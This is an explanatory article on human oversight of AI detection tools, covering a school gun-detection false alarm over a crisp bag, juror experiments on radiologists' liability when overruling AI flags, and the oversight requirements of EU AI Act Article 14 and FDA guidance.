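Investigators heard that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the district switched the system on, but couldn't confirm it because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training. UA.News reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training, a stronger claim than the Banner's account supports.

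The police department also had the correct information. A police sergeant had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the department had received it. Engel asks why none of them told the officers on their way to the school. A call from the school officer or the precinct to the district's safety office might also have stopped the response. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points".

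### What the Inspector General found about the alerts

Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawyers describe the rest as false positives. This may slightly overstate the error rate, because an alert about a toy gun would not require police even though the software had recognised the shape correctly. Either way, the positive predictive value is very low.

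Engel puts the county's false positives at 12 a day. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras, so each would produce a false alert about once every 26 months. The software can therefore seem reliable at any one camera while sending the safety office false alerts every day.

The figures also show that someone who read the alleged score of 90% as a 90% chance of a gun would be badly wrong, unless high-scoring alerts were right far more often than the rest. Safety staff who review alerts every day soon learn that almost all are false, but a principal who mainly sees alerts from her own school has less chance to learn this. Airport screeners who see many false alarms start to ignore real ones, whereas someone who rarely gets alerts may take a false one too seriously.

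Investigators concluded that the software had reacted to Allen's hand and not to the bag. They wrote that "the perceived threat was based on the student's hand movement", including its position and angle, and described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. Allen remembers holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*. These accounts are largely compatible, since a neural network can respond to a hand and the object in it together, and its output does not show how much each contributed.

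The Inspector General had also received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. Allen and his friends are Black. The investigators found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. That argument is incomplete because a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input, for example if its training images included few dark-skinned hands holding ordinary objects. A proper test would compare how often the software raises false alerts about people from different groups carrying similar things in similar light.

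Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, does not accept the finding. He also asks whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white, which nobody could determine by testing the software.

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train its executive staff and the police twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that all recipients see an alert in the same format. WMAR-2 News also reports a concern that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

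### The lawsuit and the replies to it

The four students sued on November 17, 2026, in Baltimore County Circuit Court. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the school system and the county among the defendants. The students also sued the principal, the director of school safety and individual police officers. They accuse the defendants of unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The students want damages and a court order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols.

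In their lawsuit, the students make several claims that go beyond the Inspector General's published findings. They allege that the three reviewers recognised the object as a bag of crisps, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. They also quote messages in which the school officer told the principal it had been a "bag of chips not a gun" and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". Her reply is callous, but it is also consistent with her having wanted someone to check.

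The students also dispute the company's marketing. Omnilert has said its software tells guns apart from phones, hand tools and office objects in order to "diminish false positives", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

Omnilert apologised to the students and said it would respond to the complaint in court. It argued that the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It added that the district's staff had cancelled the alert, that everyone who had received it was notified, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

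In October 2025, the company and the district said the system had worked as intended. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that emergency personnel receive the information as a third step, after a person has verified the threat. But ten members of the police department had received the Kenwood alert before the district's reviewers cancelled it. The students say the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert. If so, the first human check, which failed, determined whether they saw the picture.

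### A clarinet in Florida and a hidden gun in Nashville

A reviewer's mistake can cause a false alarm even when every message gets through. In December 2025, software from ZeroEyes, another gun detection company, mistook a Florida middle school student's clarinet for a weapon. Analysts at ZeroEyes confirmed the alert, and the school went into lockdown.

The company's procedure may make such mistakes more likely. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* explains that ZeroEyes' analysts see no live video, and their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. They therefore know the software's verdict before they judge an image. Volunteers who knew that a computer had matched two faces needed less resemblance to agree, and the analysts may likewise need less evidence to decide that an image shows a gun. Undark also reports that, according to companies,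 less than five seconds pass between capturing an image and sending officers, which would leave the analyst very little time to check it.

Omnilert's team made the same kind of mistake at Kenwood. A company that fears missing a real gun has good reason to tell its staff to approve anything doubtful, as long as someone else makes a stricter decision before police respond. Better routing would have helped at Kenwood, because the stricter reviewers there were right. In Florida, it could have helped only if someone at the school had been able to correct the analysts before the lockdown.

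Reviewers cannot respond to a gun that never triggers an alert. On January 22, 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded another before killing himself. The school's gun detection system, Omnilert, raised no alert before the shooting. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

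Mitchell later made a narrower statement to Undark, saying that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of "cameras running visual gun detection" and that the company now recommends enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. If a gun were visible only to an unconnected camera, the installation would have failed, even if the software recognised every gun it was shown. A school that wants to know the system's sensitivity should count all the guns brought onto its grounds, including those no active camera captured.

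A student who survived the shooting sued Omnilert and the installer in 2026, alleging that the company knew or should have known about the system's limits. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented school shootings. Jones said that Baltimore County officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the district described none of them in its statement.

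### Getting a cancellation to everyone who saw the alert

A reviewer's decision protects a student only if it reaches the people who might act on the alert. If the district sends an alert to the reviewers alone, a cancellation ends the matter. If it sends the alert to fifteen people at once, the cancellation has to catch up with every one of them, and whoever misses it has the same frightening picture as before. The number of mistaken responses to expect is roughly

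mistaken responses per year = cancelled alerts per year × other recipients per alert × chance that a recipient acts on a cancelled alert.

Suppose the district cancels 12 alerts a day, or 4,380 a year, and sends each one to 12 people besides the three reviewers. If each of those people acts on a cancelled alert once in 100,000 times, police will respond by mistake about once every two years. With four recipients instead of 12, that would happen about once every six years. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and some alerts may go to fewer people, but the calculation shows why training alone is a weak remedy, since even very careful recipients will eventually miss a message given enough messages and recipients.

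Security Magazine's *Maryland school district implements gun detection technology* (2023) reports that Charles County, another Maryland district, was adding Omnilert, which it describes as a platform that notifies law enforcement if it detects weapons. A district could instead send alerts only to its security staff and leave them to call the police. A principal could not then forward a cancelled alert, because she would never have received it. But everyone would depend on the security staff to answer quickly and correctly. A principal who knows the student, or can see him from her window, would have no chance to correct them, and she would learn about a real gun later. At Kenwood the review took one to two minutes, a delay that could matter if a camera spots someone with a gun before he enters the building.

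A district could keep the early warning and still reduce the risk by attaching the cancellation to the alert. Anyone who opened the link after 7:06 would then have seen "cancelled" across the image, without having to notice a separate text message. Using the app, as the Inspector General recommended, might achieve this if the app shows an alert's current status.

Police could make a final check without delaying their response. Officers could set off immediately while a dispatcher called the district's safety office and radioed them the answer. At Kenwood, the dispatcher would have had about two minutes for that call before the first officer arrived.

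## Liability and the law on human oversight

The three reviewers who cancelled the Kenwood alert were right. When a radiologist wrongly overrules an alert, a jury may have to decide whether she was negligent, and the patient's lawyer can use the alert as evidence against her.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who had earlier given radiologists sham AI results on chest X-rays, led an experiment on how jurors might judge a malpractice case involving AI. It was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a fictional lawsuit in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the patient as a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of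 a stroke. The radiologist reported no bleed on the CT scan, so the treating doctor gave a drug that made the bleed worse and left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. Of 142 people, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time. Of 140 people, 74 (52.9%) decided that there was a breach. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

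The second version changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the flag. A third version with two readings after the flag would have separated their effects. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* mentions the possibility that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI. That seems unlikely, because the radiologist had contradicted the AI. Jurors may have thought that one reading was not enough after a warning.

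### How the AI's verdict changed the jurors' verdict

The same group published an earlier experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025, using the brain bleed case and a second case about a missed lung cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the first case and 682 the second. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or their family.

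| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found the abnormality, while an AI that had missed it made no clear difference. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, though much less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes.

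These error rates can also mislead a jury. If 1% of scans show a bleed, software that calls every scan normal is wrong in only 1% of its "normal" results, although it never finds a bleed. In the breast-screening example, the software found 54 of the 60 cancers, but jurors who heard only that about 95% of its alerts were false might think this fully excused ignoring one. Jurors would need to know how common the condition is and what a careful radiologist would have seen on the scan.

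### Why agreeing can be safer for the reader

Suppose a radiologist has examined a flagged image, found nothing, and now thinks there is a probability *p* that the alert is right. Let *M* be the cost of overruling a correct alert and *F* the cost of following a wrong one. Overruling has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is less than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* < *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

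Errors may affect the patient and the radiologist differently. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as a needless recall, the radiologist should overrule the alert whenever the chance of cancer is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad for the radiologist as a needless recall, because it could lead to a lawsuit, she minimizes her own risk by overruling only when the chance is below 1 in 201, or 0.5%. For a woman with a 2% chance of cancer, the radiologist protects herself by ordering a recall that the woman would be better off without.

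The AI makes this conflict worse, but most of it would exist without it. In the brain-bleed case, the flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient from 56.3% to 72.9%, a factor of 1.3. If the radiologist's cost ratio rose by the same factor, from 200 to 260, her threshold would fall only from 0.5% to 0.4%. The flag might matter more if it also encourages patients to sue, which the experiments did not measure.

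The incentive is also weaker when the AI's verdict is "normal". Participants were not significantly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake, so a radiologist who doubts the AI still has good reason to order another test. Fear of lawsuits should therefore produce more false alarms than missed findings. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order follow-up scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and make patients more anxious (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

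But neither experiment included a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a wrong alert, for example through an unnecessary biopsy. Jurors would plausibly punish this less, since the harm is usually smaller, but the experiments did not test that.

### The same treatment with and without the AI's agreement

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who followed an AI's treatment advice with doctors who rejected it. Every version of the experiment described a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

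Rearranging the average ratings by the dose the patient received makes the effect of the AI's agreement easier to see.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

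The AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians gave significantly higher ratings only when the AI supported a nonstandard dose, and German laypeople only when it supported the standard one. The physicians' opinions matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose views often decide a case. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had tested the same scenario on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and the newer American results replicate theirs.

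Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The same result is less welcome when the AI is wrong, because a doctor who doubts its advice may be safer in court if she follows it anyway. But the effect was modest, and even the lowest average rating was above the middle of the scale. Choosing a dose also differs from reading a scan, where jurors may believe the right answer was visible.

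### From vignettes to real trials

Vignettes can show how one detail changes people's judgement, because the stories participants read are otherwise identical, but they can't show how often radiologists will lose lawsuits. In Bernstein's experiments, participants decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A real plaintiff must also prove that the breach caused the injury, and each side can call experts to dispute the other's account.

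Real jurors also see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that laypeople who can see an abnormality once someone points it out are hard to convince that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI mark on the image might strengthen this hindsight bias. Reading the scan twice might then look worse, because the radiologist missed a spot both times that seems obvious in hindsight.

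Deliberation could make the effect of a second reading larger or smaller. If twelve jurors thought like the participants who read about one reading, at least seven would initially favour the plaintiff about 94% of the time, compared with 47% if they thought like those who read about two. But jurors may change their minds as they deliberate, and many courts require more than a bare majority for a verdict.

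There is little real litigation to compare with the vignettes. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Most malpractice claims are also settled outside the public record. Lawsuits over new imaging technology have often taken years to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first CT lawsuit came eight years after CT was introduced, and the first MRI lawsuit came four years after MRI was, according to Berlin's figures.

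### Proposals to protect doctors

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice. The AMA also wants protection for doctors who use a product as intended when it harms a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, adds that the AMA would hold hospitals and insurers responsible for errors if they required doctors to use a specific product.

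A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would favour agreement, because it would make overruling the AI even riskier. Protecting doctors whether they followed or overruled it would remove that bias, but could also weaken the legal reason to check the image carefully, unless doctors still had to show that they had done so. It would also leave injured patients dependent on claims against manufacturers, which can fail. In an Alabama case about software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

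British doctors face a similar problem. Medical Protection, a doctors' organisation, warns that they risk a negligence claim if they reject good advice from software and may become the "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). Courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes it harder to sue the manufacturer instead.

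### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight before anyone is harmed. Article 14, which covers AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, mentions automation bias by name. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

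As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

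These duties fall on the provider, not on the individual radiologist or police officer. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. A hospital that gave its radiologists the right to overrule the software but no time to examine the images would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

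Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition searches. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act's introductory text also allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and it does not require either person to reach an answer without knowing the other's.

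Even two independent checks might confirm only that two faces look alike. Another provision addresses this by barring police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a retrospective search. The judge in the Kentucky case said much the same about arrests. But the word "solely" still allows police to rely on weak corroboration, such as a lineup with a lookalike in it.

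### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements in July 2026. The new date depends on how the Act classifies the system.

| Date | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, law enforcement, education, employment and border control |
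| August 2, 2028 | Systems embedded in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, including medical devices |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the two categories, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the second. The first date therefore applies to police facial recognition, while the second generally applies to software that reads mammograms or marks polyps, if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it.

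Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that this exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A police force with an older facial recognition system may therefore have almost three more years before these requirements apply.

### Whether awareness of a bias reduces it

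A common objection to Article 14 is that people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. Wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. A provider that only added a warning about over-reliance to its manual would probably change little.

Awareness is only one of the article's requirements, since providers must also design for effective oversight and let people override the output. The power to override is necessary, but it does not answer the objection, because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could reject every suggestion and still followed many of the wrong ones. That power is also less useful if a radiologist expects a jury to hold using it against her.

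Design measures are a better reply than warnings in a manual because they can control when the reader sees the AI's advice. The safety net in the German screening study hid its alert until the radiologist had judged the images herself. Making readers decide first seems to reduce their reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice, but it might also protect them in court. In Bernstein's experiment, fewer people found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

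Article 14 does not require such a design or limit how often people may follow wrong verdicts. A regulator could define "effectively" more precisely by asking providers to test operators on cases the system gets wrong. Providers would report how many of those errors the operators caught and how many correct verdicts they overruled.

### The position of the US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. In its 2022 guidance on that exemption, the FDA warned that people are more prone to automation bias when software gives them a single answer instead of several options, or when they have to act quickly. The agency relaxed its approach to some single-answer software in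 January 2026, but image analysis remained outside the exemption.

That guidance helps developers determine whether their software counts as a medical device, but it does not give operators of image classifiers the kind of support that Article 14 requires. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But monitoring after a product goes on sale may be the only practical way to learn whether readers become complacent after several years of mostly correct results.
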